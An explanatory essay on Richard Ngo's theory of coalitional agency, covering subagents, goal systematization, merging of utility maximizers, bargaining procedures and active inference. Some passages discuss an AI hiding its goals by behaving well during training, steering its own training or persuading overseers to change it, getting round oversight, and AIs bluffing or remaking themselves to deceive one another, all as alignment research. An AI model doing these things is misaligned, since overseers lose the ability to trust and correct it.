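# Richard Ngo's Essays on Coalitional Agency and a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency

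## The idea of an agent as a coalition, and what it was meant to do for alignment

Coalitional agency is the view that an intelligent agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of which consists of smaller agents in turn. The view applies to a single mind and also to a company or a country, whose members are whole people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, proposed it in essays from 2024 and 2025. He was working independently by the time of the 2025 essay. He hopes to turn the view into a mathematical theory, which he expects to help with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals fit what people want from them.

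### Terms and forerunners

The rival view is expected utility maximization, the standard model of a rational agent in economics and game theory. An expected utility maximizer has beliefs in the form of probabilities and goals in the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome would be. It picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40%. She values staying dry with her hands free at 10, getting soaked at 0, and carrying the umbrella at 7 whether or not it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home has an average utility of 6, so she takes it. The model gives her one set of beliefs and one utility function, so it can't describe conflict between parts of her.

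A subagent is a part of an agent that has roughly consistent beliefs and goals of its own. For example, one part of a person may want to finish some work tonight and believe the deadline is firm, while another part wants to sleep and believes an hour in the morning will do. The standard of consistency can be chosen. Ngo's subagents are small under a strict standard, perhaps a person's beliefs and desires about a single object, but a whole ideology can count under a loose one.

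Ngo wants a scale-free theory of agency, meaning one that holds equally for parts of a mind, whole minds, and groups of any size. Such a theory would use the same terms and rules to explain a person's indecision about whether to work or sleep and an argument between two housemates over the heating.

The broad idea is old, as Ngo says. Marvin Minsky built his 1986 book *Society of Mind* on it. A more direct influence was Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents. In his series of posts on "geometric rationality", Garrabrant argues that a bargain between agents need not obey the usual axioms of expected utility. He rejects one of them, the independence axiom.

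The closest relative of Ngo's idea is in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), where the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematics of agents made of agents. As a working test, he counts a group as an agent if crediting it with beliefs and aims helps predict what it does, which is usually true of a corporation but not usually of a crowd in a shopping mall. He wants a formalism in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object. A model in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent and so cannot be part of a larger one. He also wants to be able to describe a whole that gains power at its parts' expense, or one that is kind to them.

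A reviewer of Kulveit's post gave an example showing that a group of agents is not automatically an agent itself. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each choice makes sense individually, because a player who expects the other to outguess any fixed choice does best by being random. But no utility function over the joint results could make two random tosses the single best plan for the pair, since an average of several outcomes is never better than the best of them. The players can therefore each have an intention without the pair having one. Any scale-free theory has to explain when a group of agents does form a larger agent.

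### The argument for ever simpler goals

Ngo wrote *Coalitional agency* (2024) to answer a worry he had developed in earlier posts in the same sequence. The worry is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become a squiggle-maximizer, an AI that pursues one simple goal of no value to humans as far as it can. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pictured an AI filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes. Ngo presented the argument as his own reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking and did not claim to endorse it.

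Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence is largely the discovery of patterns. Finding a pattern lets a mind describe the world more compactly, as when a physicist remembers a law instead of a table of measurements. A mind therefore compresses its beliefs about the world as it becomes more intelligent. Ngo assumes that it also compresses its goals, because he sees no sharp distinction between representing a goal and representing a belief.

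A highly compressed goal would probably be a sum over many separate pieces, so that interactions between the pieces don't matter. It would also avoid limits that are complicated to define. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room that covers all the edge cases, whereas a limit drawn from physics, such as everywhere a signal from here could ever reach, is simpler. Ngo compares this to a utilitarian who starts out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness and ends up treating them all as rough guides to a single quantity, happiness. He calls this process value systematization. Training might not correct it in an AI, because a system that knows it is in training could behave well regardless of its goals, to earn trust for later. Its goals could then grow simpler while its behavior stayed the same.

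One reader objected that a dog's goals look more complex than a paramecium's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. A smarter mind may represent each of its old goals more compactly but gain so many new ones that its goals become more complex overall. This seems a strong objection, and if it is right, there is less drift toward simple goals for coalitional agency to prevent.

### Why goals can neither stay fixed nor change freely

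If the drift is real, either people or the AI might stop it. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo has little to add about people and concentrates on the AI. He begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal, since an agent whose goal changes will stop working toward the original one and won't want to change back. Agents should therefore be conservative about their goals.

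Goals are framed in concepts, and concepts change as an agent learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. He becomes much smarter and realizes that souls, heaven and hell do not exist. The sensible course is to drop the goal or find a reasonable successor, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If the goal were completely fixed, he would have to base his decisions on ever more convoluted hypotheticals about what would help his soul if God existed after all, and keep an entire abandoned worldview in his head for the sake of one goal. So Ngo expects real agents to be somewhat conservative about their goals but also to systematize them to some extent. He proposes treating the trade-off between the two as a negotiation, and he starts with three assumptions.

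### What the negotiation requires

Ngo assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents, each looking after its own interests with some awareness of its situation and something like a sense of self-preservation. He acknowledges that in 2024 people still disputed whether AI systems as wholes had such awareness, and that attributing it to their parts was even more speculative. He defends the assumption on the grounds that internal conflict in humans is hard to describe without it, and that patterns found in one kind of agent often recur in other kinds and at other scales. He considers it plausible for high-level subagents, such as one corresponding to a broad worldview, but less plausible for subagents at lower levels.

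The appeal to recurrence across scales is circular. A scale-free theory is supposed to establish that recurrence, so it is a weak reason to accept one of the theory's starting points. The human evidence is stronger on its own, though it doesn't show that other kinds of agents work the same way.

Ngo next assumes that an agent has a higher-order goal of systematizing its other goals, and that bargaining between this goal and the ordinary ones decides how the ordinary ones develop. But a neural network learns by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers after each error, regardless of any bargain among its goals. If the goals reached an agreement, the next update would overwrite it. Ngo replies that in the long run AIs will have several ways to influence their own training. They may select or create the data they learn from, choose what to try out or even how to think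 based on how the training procedure will respond, or persuade the people in charge to change the training. This list leaves open whether an AI would use these methods to carry out an agreement among its own goals.

Ngo's remaining assumption is that external incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but do shift the bargaining power of its different goals and make binding agreements among them easier or harder. This raises what is probably the hardest problem in the essay, which is what would make such an agreement binding when a single mind has no court to enforce it.

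Suppose a woman of twenty-five promises to give a tenth of her income to her church for life. By forty-five she has lost her faith. Keeping the promise is expensive, it rests on what she now regards as a mistake, and the younger self she made it to no longer exists. Ngo recognizes that later selves would face enormous pressure to break such promises. He also recognizes that functional decision theory, a well-known solution, doesn't work here. On that theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. This can justify keeping a promise without enforcement, because an agent disposed to cheat never gets the deal if the other party can foresee the breach. But the younger self typically knows too little to foresee what the older, cleverer one will do, so her trust doesn't depend on the older self's real disposition.

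Ngo instead argues from symmetry. The woman of forty-five has projects that she would like her sixty-five-year-old self to honour. If she releases herself from a promise because her younger self was mistaken, her older self, who will know even more, can abandon her projects for the same reason. Every self except the first and last both inherits promises and would like to make some. A mind whose selves trust one another to keep promises can carry out plans that a mind without such trust cannot, so all of them gain from the practice. Ngo suggests that many agents might converge on it as a Schelling point, a solution that parties settle on without communicating because it stands out.

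The argument has an obvious gap, because breaking an earlier promise undermines the promises an agent makes today only if its later selves treat the breach as a precedent. People's later selves often do, through habit and self-respect. The link could be weak for an AI whose successors differ greatly from it. Ngo doesn't claim to have closed the gap, and he says a key goal of the research is to find out whether such a Schelling point exists.

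He does have two supporting considerations. One is that honouring such bargains may take only a small share of a powerful agent's resources. Yudkowsky might object that the bargains break down once agents are much smarter than humans. Ngo replies that greater intelligence opens up more deals from which everyone gains, and that he can easily fulfil the wishes of his past selves because he now has more resources. He hopes AIs will reason the same way about humans, but warns against wishful thinking. The warning is warranted. When Ngo later made a similar appeal to the size of the universe, one commenter was unmoved because he mostly valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last. An agent with those values still loses a little when it gives away a small share.

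The other consideration comes from updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. The theory is motivated by the idea that agents shouldn't want to change how they make decisions. Ngo reads its main prescription as "respect your past selves". He therefore sees it as another route to the same result, based on what later agents would freely choose rather than what earlier agents impose through promises. The fit is imperfect because the theory also requires agents to respect hypothetical past selves who never existed.

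If the assumptions hold, an agent's history strongly affects what it becomes. A crude early goal can keep its influence among much more sophisticated later ones because it gained that influence first, as Ngo thinks his childhood goals have in him. He sees the same pattern in countries. The United States began as a coalition of states and has weighed their rights against central power ever since. Squiggle-maximizers, by contrast, would turn out much the same from any starting point.

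A coalition can also struggle to function if every subagent has a say in every decision, much as the economist Robin Hanson describes organizations rotting when the boundaries between their parts dissolve. Ngo considers giving each subagent a clear remit or reorganizing them from time to time, but he notes that subagents have little reason to trust a reorganization from the top.

### Two claims about alignment

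In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo first concludes that an AI may itself resist becoming a squiggle-maximizer if its ordinary goals have enough bargaining power. Squiggle-maximization is then the extreme case in which the drive to systematize always prevails over those goals.

This would be only limited good news, because an AI that keeps its goals keeps the bad ones too. Since early goals can lock in their share, a great deal would depend on which goals its early training produced. A coalition also protects only its members, and nothing in the theory makes humans members. One reader who liked the essay thought that evolution favours coalition-builders, and cited the Persian and Roman empires, which let peoples who surrendered keep their religion and customs. But the same reader granted that a coalitional superintelligence might respect human values no more than humans respect those of ants.

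Ngo's other claim partly answers this. Oversight may be useful even if the AI could evade it, because it changes the balance among the subagents. Suppose one of them shares human aims and could easily warn people that the others do not. The others then have a reason to give it more weight, so it may gain influence without ever sending a warning. An accountant who could report a dishonest firm to the regulator is in a similar position. The claim is attractive because safeguards are usually judged by whether the AI could get round them, and it gives a reason to value even those that the AI could. But it requires a human-friendly subagent that already exists, understands its own leverage and cannot be silenced by the rest. Most of this depends on the assumption about situational awareness, the one Ngo defends most cautiously.

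### From the picture to a research plan

Ngo later set out a technical plan in four steps, to which he was giving most of his time:

1. Find a mathematical, scale-free theory that describes intelligent agents through the interactions of their subagents.
2. Search the weights and activations of neural networks for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts, and so locate subagents, their subagents, and so on down.
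3. Work out what behaviour goes with each subagent, and build up maps of what motivates the most advanced AI systems.
4. Monitor which subagents are active, in order to detect lies, anomalies and the like.

He gave tests for the first step. A successful theory should explain known phenomena such as the Waluigi effect, which *thoughts on the waluigi effect* defines as the tendency for training a language model to have a desirable property to make it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The theory should also solve puzzles such as the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent choosing between five dollars and ten reasons about its own choice and can wrongly conclude that it should take the five. (If it is certain not to take the ten, then "taking the ten would yield nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic, and the agent may act on it.) In Ngo's version, one subagent works out the value of taking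 five and another the value of taking ten. The whole agent chooses well only if the two reason about each other in the right way, which he leaves the theory to specify.

Ngo models the second step on a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues, who searched for beliefs inside language models by looking for the consistency that probability theory requires. A theory of subagents would supply a different pattern to look for. The maps in the third step would improve with effort. Ngo gives a hypothetical example in which the highest-level subagents account for 80% of the variance in an AI's choices and the next level accounts for 80% of the remainder, for a total of 96%. He concedes that monitoring would be incomplete, because low-level subagents might combine to produce behaviour that can't be detected at the higher level. But he expects that even an AI much more intelligent than humans would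 find it hard to arrange its thinking that way on purpose.

Ngo was working on the first step. He said he would work on it even if he thought the other three would fail, because he trusts that fundamental knowledge is worth having. In 2026 he still held that the principles of agency are scale-free.

Not everyone expects the first step to succeed. In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, its author doubted that a clean theory exists for agents with limited computing power, and thought different models might suit different aspects of agency. A defender of the search for such a theory replied that the flaws in expected utility maximization are clues to a better one, as anomalies in physics were before Einstein, but accepted that this assumes a clean theory exists.

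Another reader, also pessimistic about the first step, worried separately about the later ones. Today's networks may be "kludgy messes" without any neat arrangement of subagents, in which case even a correct theory would not match anything in them. The reply in the same discussion was that if systems converge on such a structure as they become more capable agents, some trace of it should already stand out from noise in current language models. The theory would then fit better as AI advanced, whereas methods that work upward from small circuits would fit worse. This is a good partial answer, and researchers can check its prediction on existing models. But it depends entirely on the assumption that systems converge in this way. If a search found no trace, a defender could still say that the models were not yet capable enough, so it would help to specify in advance how clear the trace should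 be, and in which models.

Jeremy Gillen, who also works on the theory of agents, objects to the whole direction. He argues that a safe AI needs stable goals, meaning that it should keep pursuing known, predictable outcomes even after it discovers facts and concepts its makers never had. Ngo's framework makes conflict central to the agent, and conflict among parties of limited rationality is messy and depends on details, so it looks hard to prove anything about how the agent as a whole will end up. Gillen allows that no existing theory of limited agents delivers stability either, and that the coalitional approach might conceivably help to find one, but he thinks other directions are more promising.

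This is a persuasive argument about what to build. It has less force against coalitional agency as a description of minds, because if minds do grow as coalitions, alignment researchers will have to deal with their instability whichever theory they prefer. The medieval believer is a problem for Gillen too, since an agent that kept its original goal through every discovery would end up serving a heaven it knew was not real. Another commenter suggested that the process by which goals change should be stable, so that an agent could accept new values if they came from a procedure it endorsed. Ngo's bargaining among subagents is one candidate for such a procedure, if someone can show that the bargains hold.

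## Why a group of utility maximizers might not merge into one

In March 2025 Ngo approached the problem of bargains differently, asking what several expected utility maximizers would become if they joined to form a single agent. The standard answer is one larger expected utility maximizer. If that were right, coalitions would be a temporary stage on the way to unified agents, and a separate theory of them would have little to explain.

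The idea that AIs would merge in this way is older than Ngo's essays. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) likened cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two corporations. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging reduces this work but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working for its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than corporations, since two AIs could create a third to serve them both. He later wrote in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that he expected AIs to cooperate far more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions.

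### Harsanyi's theorem and the cake

The standard answer rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. It assumes that each member of a group ranks gambles as an expected utility maximizer would, and that the group does too. It also assumes that the group respects unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher. For two members, it follows that

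group utility = w1·u1 + w2·u2

where u1 and u2 are the members' utilities and w1 and w2 are positive weights.

To see why the formula is a sum, suppose Ann likes apples most, Bob likes strawberries most, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their favorite or both get a coconut. In another, the toss decides which of them gets their favorite while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of their favorite in either gamble, so the group must rank the two gambles equally. If the group's utility is zero when both get coconuts, then its utility when both get their favorites must equal its utility when only Ann does plus its utility when only Bob does. When a choice affects only Ann, the group must rank gambles as she does, so her share of the total is her own utility times a constant.

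The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* explains that everyone's utility counts, but some people's may count for more than others'.

Ngo's objection starts with an example in which no weighting of two agents' utilities makes the merged agent prefer an even split. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, so a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. Suppose they merge into an agent that maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities and has ten cakes to hand out. If the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, each cake adds more to the total when it goes to Alice, so she gets all ten. If the weights are reversed, Bob gets all ten. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so the merged agent is indifferent, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give all the cakes to one of them.

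Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, which would be fair. But an expected utility maximizer can never prefer a toss to both of its outcomes, as in the earlier game of heads and tails. One reader thought a risk-loving gambler was a counterexample, since the gambler might prefer an even chance of $0 or $2 to a sure $1. Ngo replied that the gambler would still prefer a sure $2 to the gamble.

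Preferring the coin toss violates the independence axiom, which requires that the ranking of two options not change when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. Suppose the merged agent ranks "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either. Mixing each option half and half with "all to Bob" turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. Under the axiom, the agent should still rank the two equally, but it prefers the toss.

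### Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom

Garrabrant thinks the axiom is at fault. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. The husband prefers Boston more strongly than the wife prefers Atlanta, so they would choose Boston. Then he learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much better than either city, and she would like it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because the likelier outcome already favors the husband so much. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Boston and Atlanta.

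The usual defense of the axiom is that people who violate it will lose money. Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they still prefer Boston, they will pay to undo a plan they freely chose a week earlier. Garrabrant answers that they would turn the offer down, because they chose the plan for its fairness across both possible outcomes, and it is still fair after the bad news.

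*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 explainer of Garrabrant's series, links this preference for fairness to Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains over what each would have had without a deal. If two people want a cake that can't be divided, giving it to one of them scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The explainer also says this approach has drawbacks, since such an agent has to remember which plan it is carrying out, and a newly discovered option can reverse its preference between two old ones.

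Readers of Garrabrant's post tried to save the axiom. One proposed that the couple's utility function depends on whether the job offer came, so that "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta" are different outcomes. This works for the example as told. But if the chance of the job had been only 1%, the husband would have gained little from it in advance, and the fair choice would presumably have been Boston. The utility function would then have to depend on the odds of the offer as well, and the axiom rules out very little if it allows that.

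Another reader argued that the husband should get Boston and compensate his wife, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big to compensate for easily. He also asked why a husband can have preferences if a couple can't. The reader answered that a group may have good reasons to use an inefficient rule, such as limited information or a lack of trust, but that the result is a mechanism and shouldn't count as the group's preference. This distinction is sensible for couples, but it is harder to maintain if a person is also a group of subagents, because then a person's choices may come from such a mechanism too.

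### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo had not taken the linear utilities in the cake example seriously. An agent with linear utility is as happy with an even chance of twenty cakes as with ten for certain, though a person might hate to take that risk. If merging raises the prize to slightly more than twenty, both agents should accept an even chance of it. The merged agent can be indifferent to which of them gets the cakes and give everything to whichever is easier to serve.

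To illustrate with numbers that are not Greenblatt's, suppose Alice and Bob each have 10 units of ingredients. A fair coin toss will determine whose cakes take 0.9 units each, while the other's will take 1. If they work alone, each will get either 11.1 cakes or 10, for an average of about 10.6. If they merge before the toss and use all 20 units for the person whose cakes take less, that person gets 22.2 cakes and the other gets none, for an average of about 11.1 each, so both gain by merging.

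Greenblatt added that maximizing a weighted sum of utilities splits the cakes between the agents when each extra cake adds less utility than the last. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of its number of cakes, a merged agent with ten cakes and equal weights gives each of them five. If it gives Alice's utility twice the weight of Bob's, she gets eight and he gets two.

Ngo agreed with all of this but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. In the example, whoever loses the toss gets no cakes but could have had 10 by walking away with the ingredients. Alice can also gain by lying. If she needs 1 unit per cake but reports needing only 0.8, the merged agent uses all 20 units for her and she gets 20 cakes. Bob has the same incentive to lie, so neither can trust the other's report. Greenblatt had already said that he was more sympathetic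 to objections based on hidden information.

Ngo rewrote the passage after this exchange. He had originally complained that a coin toss gives one side priority forever. In the new version, he adds that the loser has a strong incentive to back out. He grants that these problems could be seen as the practical difficulties any idealized theory meets, but he prefers to see them as hints of something deeper. Once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing protects their separate interests, which is dangerous if they could not foresee every situation.

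The revised argument is more modest and easier to defend. Linear agents can benefit from merging, but only if someone can enforce the deal and check the agents' claims about themselves.

### Procedures in which honesty pays

Ngo concludes that agents who can't guarantee one another's honesty will want to use an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. Averaging utilities usually isn't incentive-compatible, because the only way to learn an agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent may lie.

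His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Since Alice gets the other piece, she can protect herself by cutting two pieces that she values equally. Neither has to tell the other anything about their tastes, and each gets a piece they value at half the cake or more.

The example supports Ngo's point slightly less well than he suggests. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob only wants chocolate. She can cut off a piece with just over half the chocolate, which Bob will take, and keep almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure guarantees each of them a fair minimum, but honest cutting is Alice's best choice only if she doesn't know Bob's tastes.

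Ngo doesn't expect every problem to have such a neat solution. He lists some simple procedures that a group could use more widely:

- Each member has sole charge of one type of decision.
- The group picks a member at random for each decision.
- The members vote between two options.
- One member chooses which other member will decide.
- The group uses different methods for different types of decision.

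Limiting the vote to two options matters because it leaves voters no reason to support the one they like less. With three options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting for their second choice instead of a favorite that has no chance of winning.

All of these procedures leave members with some control, including over problems nobody foresaw when they made the agreement. This is why Ngo wants agents to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. A complete deal over outcomes has to specify what happens in every situation, and twenty yes-or-no questions about the future have more than a million combinations of answers. A couple can agree that one of them handles the money and the other handles the house without listing every bill and every leak.

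Ngo compares four things that a group of agents could form:

| What the group forms | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy, with an action for every situation | Pareto optimal, so nobody could do better without someone else doing worse | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| An expected utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and the members have no way to construct it |
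| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can construct it | Breaks down if members act strategically, and is hard to reason about |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, possible to construct, and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

The procedure in the last row still has a serious drawback for a theory of agents, because it has no beliefs or goals of its own and only turns those of its members into a decision. An expected utility maximizer is easier to describe, since it does whatever best serves its goals according to its beliefs. Ngo tries to fix this drawback with a more elaborate design that uses markets, auctions and votes.

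He also leaves open which procedure the members would choose. He expects standard solutions such as Nash bargaining to apply in principle, though he knew of little work on the question. He finds a tantalizing hint in a bargaining solution called ROSE, which drops an axiom of independence, as Garrabrant does. But the two axioms may share only a name. In bargaining theory, "independence" usually means that removing an option nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result, whereas the axiom Garrabrant drops is about mixing gambles.

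### The Pareto frontier

The LessWrong commenter cousin_it made a more general case for the standard answer. Two AIs that merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, because otherwise they could find a merger that both preferred. And every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

We can see why by plotting every possible deal on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can toss a coin to choose between deals, the plotted shape has no dents. So at any point on its outer edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The line's slope gives a weight for each person's utility, and the deal at that point maximizes the weighted sum.

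With linear utilities, the edge may be straight, so that many deals tie. In that case, cousin_it suggests that the AIs toss a weighted coin as they merge, then become an agent that aims for one end of the edge or the other, depending on the result. Dai had described a similar problem years earlier, in which one AI wants at least 60% of the universe to become paperclips, another wants at least 60% to become staples, and neither values a smaller share. An agent that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. A reader suggested the same remedy of tossing a trusted coin and then building an agent with the winner's goal.

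Ngo didn't dispute the geometry, but replied with the example of a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. Their choices will sometimes clash, perhaps because they couldn't talk first, so they fall short of the Pareto frontier. They could reach it if one became a dictator who took full account of the other's wishes, but the other would object because a dictator has little reason to keep doing so once in power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for much the same reason. Ngo is interested in mergers that the existing agents could build without trusting anyone that much, and he wants a standard of rationality for these mergers other than Pareto optimality.

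A result in economics gives Ngo some support. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make full efficiency impossible. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what a good is worth to themselves, and it isn't certain in advance that they should trade. Then no voluntary, incentive-compatible procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

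cousin_it is still partly right, though. If Alice and Bob compare only the incentive-compatible procedures, and can toss coins to choose between them, the best ones still maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Economists often model bargaining this way. But the weighted sum only describes how they choose a procedure. The group they form doesn't have to behave like an expected utility maximizer afterwards, which is enough for Ngo's purposes.

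### The revelation principle

Another reader liked the idea of coalitional agency but thought that Ngo's definition of a coalitional agent as an incentive-compatible procedure was empty. The objection relies on the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. Under this principle, any procedure in which people act strategically has an equivalent in which they do best by telling the truth.

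Suppose two people make sealed bids in an auction and the winner pays the winning bid. If each thinks the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best strategy is to bid half of one's own valuation, so someone who values the item at $80 bids $40. If the auctioneer instead asks for true valuations and halves them, the winner and the price stay the same, but the bidders no longer have a reason to understate their valuations, because the auctioneer does it for them. In the same way, any group of liars becomes an incentive-compatible procedure if we count their lying strategies as part of the procedure.

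This is a good objection to the definition but a weaker one to Ngo's argument against averaging utilities, because the revelation principle doesn't make every outcome achievable. If a result depends on members being honest when they have no reason to be, no redescription will produce it. Economists use the principle to prove impossibility results like Myerson and Satterthwaite's.

The same reader proposed a different test, which judges how much a group resembles an agent by how close it comes to Pareto efficiency, and counts friction between members against it. The reader also accused Ngo of confusing a mechanism with its outcome. For example, a perfectly competitive market can reach an efficient result without anyone collecting and averaging the traders' utilities. That is correct, but it assumes that no trader has relevant information that others lack, and Ngo is worried about hidden information.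 The test seems a useful addition, since it allows for degrees and could apply to groups of any size.

### Whether AIs could prove what they want

AIs might overcome the problem of trust if they could show each other their source code. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Dai described a way to do this, which he calls secure joint construction and credits to Tim Freeman. Two AIs together supervise the building of a new AI that runs the code the first AI claims as its own. The first AI then hands its resources to the new one and shuts down. The second AI knows what code the new one runs because it watched the construction.

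Ngo replied that this helps only if the code contains an explicit utility function. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can see all of it and still not know what the AI wants. Even with an explicit utility function, an AI could manipulate the negotiation. It might bluff that it gets very angry without cake to win a larger share, then use the construction process to turn itself into an AI for which this is true, which would prove its claim and improve its bargaining position.

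Dai suggested basing the merger on what each AI originally wanted, using records of its training. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's real goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI can put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. Old records may not resolve the question either, since a sincere change of goals is hard to tell from better concealment. cousin_it answered that AIs might deliberately develop a way to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions, as the United States and the Soviet Union left some of each other's spies in place so that they could report that no attack was coming. Two AIs with this ability could then merge efficiently, which Ngo considers unachievable.

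How far Ngo's argument applies to AIs therefore depends partly on whether they can make themselves readable to one another. Ngo thinks merging depends more on whether agents' goals are readable than on whether the agents are expected utility maximizers. Companies can acquire one another fairly easily because they come close to having a simple goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries because a royal family's interests stood in for the much messier interests of its people.

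This led Dai to worry that if agents with simple, explicit goals can merge easily, everyone else will be under pressure to become like them, perhaps before they understand what they value. Ngo accepted that he was in effect looking for a way to get the benefits of simple, readable goals without that pressure. He was hopeful partly because few of the agents alive at any time want their goals simplified, which gives them a reason to agree not to compete by simplifying them. But each could still gain by being the first to break such an agreement, so it would need enforcement as much as the mergers do.

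## How subagents inside one mind could share control

In the second half of the 2025 essay, Ngo asks how the parts of a single mind could settle their disagreements without rewarding the parts that lie. He begins with active inference, a neuroscience theory of how beliefs and goals build up over time.

### Goals as firm predictions

Active inference grew out of predictive coding, which describes the brain as a stack of layers. The lowest layer predicts what the senses will pick up, and each higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below. Errors pass upward, and the layers adjust until the predictions match the activity. This explains why someone can stare at a picture of black and white blotches and see nothing, then see a dog as soon as a friend mentions one. The expectation of a dog passes down to the layers that detect shapes, and they then pick out a dog among the blotches.

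Active inference explains action in the same way. When a prediction conflicts with an observation, an agent can revise the prediction or change the world to fit it. If a woman's brain firmly predicts that she will be warm but she feels a draft, she shuts the window. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so firm that acting to make it true is easier than giving it up.

Ngo likes that active inference unites beliefs and goals. Expected utility maximization treats them as separate, even though people frame both in the same concepts. Utility maximization is also a special case of active inference, which represents goals as a probability distribution over outcomes. The logarithm of each probability can serve as that outcome's utility.

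In the earlier umbrella example, the woman's utilities were 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 7 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting soaked. In active inference, she would predict these outcomes with probabilities of about 95.3%, 4.7% and 0.004%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.05, −3.05 and −10.05, which are her utilities minus 10.05. With a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores −4.05 on average and taking it scores −3.05, so she still takes it. The two approaches match only if we ignore the value of information, because active inference agents also act to learn.

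One commenter pointed out that this definition counts many addictions, biases and unwanted habits as goals. That may be an advantage for addictions, since a smoker who wants to quit does seem to contain a part that wants cigarettes, and a theory of subagents should accommodate that. Biases are harder to count as goals, because someone who always underestimates how long a job will take has a belief that resists evidence, but may do nothing to make it true. The definition therefore has to require acting to make a belief true as well as holding it against the evidence.

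Ngo objects that active inference does not account for strategic behavior between the goals of one agent. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so he expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning such conflicts. Active inference agents cooperate internally and act strategically only toward other agents, so the theory treats one scale as special. Another commenter thought that evolution may justify this, because the subsystems of one animal survive or die together, while separate animals also compete. That is a good reason to expect less conflict within a mind than between minds, though the example of the smoker suggests that there is still some.

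### A market for beliefs

When parts of a mind make different predictions, the standard approach is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident parts. Ngo objects that this rewards strategic reporting. Suppose two parts with equal weight estimate how many minutes it takes to walk to the station. One reports 10. The other believes it takes 20, but reporting that honestly would make the average 15, so it can report 30 to move the average to 20. The first part can then report −10 to bring the average back to 10, leaving neither report useful as an estimate of the walking time.

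Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true. Suppose a share in "the walk takes more than 15 minutes" costs 40 cents. A part that thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 20 cents by buying a share. Its purchases push the price up, and it should stop buying at 60 cents, because above that it would expect to lose money. The market price serves as the whole agent's belief.

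Subagents can specialize in subjects they know about and profit from inconsistent prices. If "rain" sells for 60 cents and "no rain" for 50, a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

Garrabrant induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this idea into a theory of belief for agents with limited computing power. The traders are computer programs, and they can also bet on unproved mathematical statements. The only condition on the prices is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a program can spot a pattern in the statements that turn out to be true, the prices must eventually reflect it, or the program would make unlimited profits.

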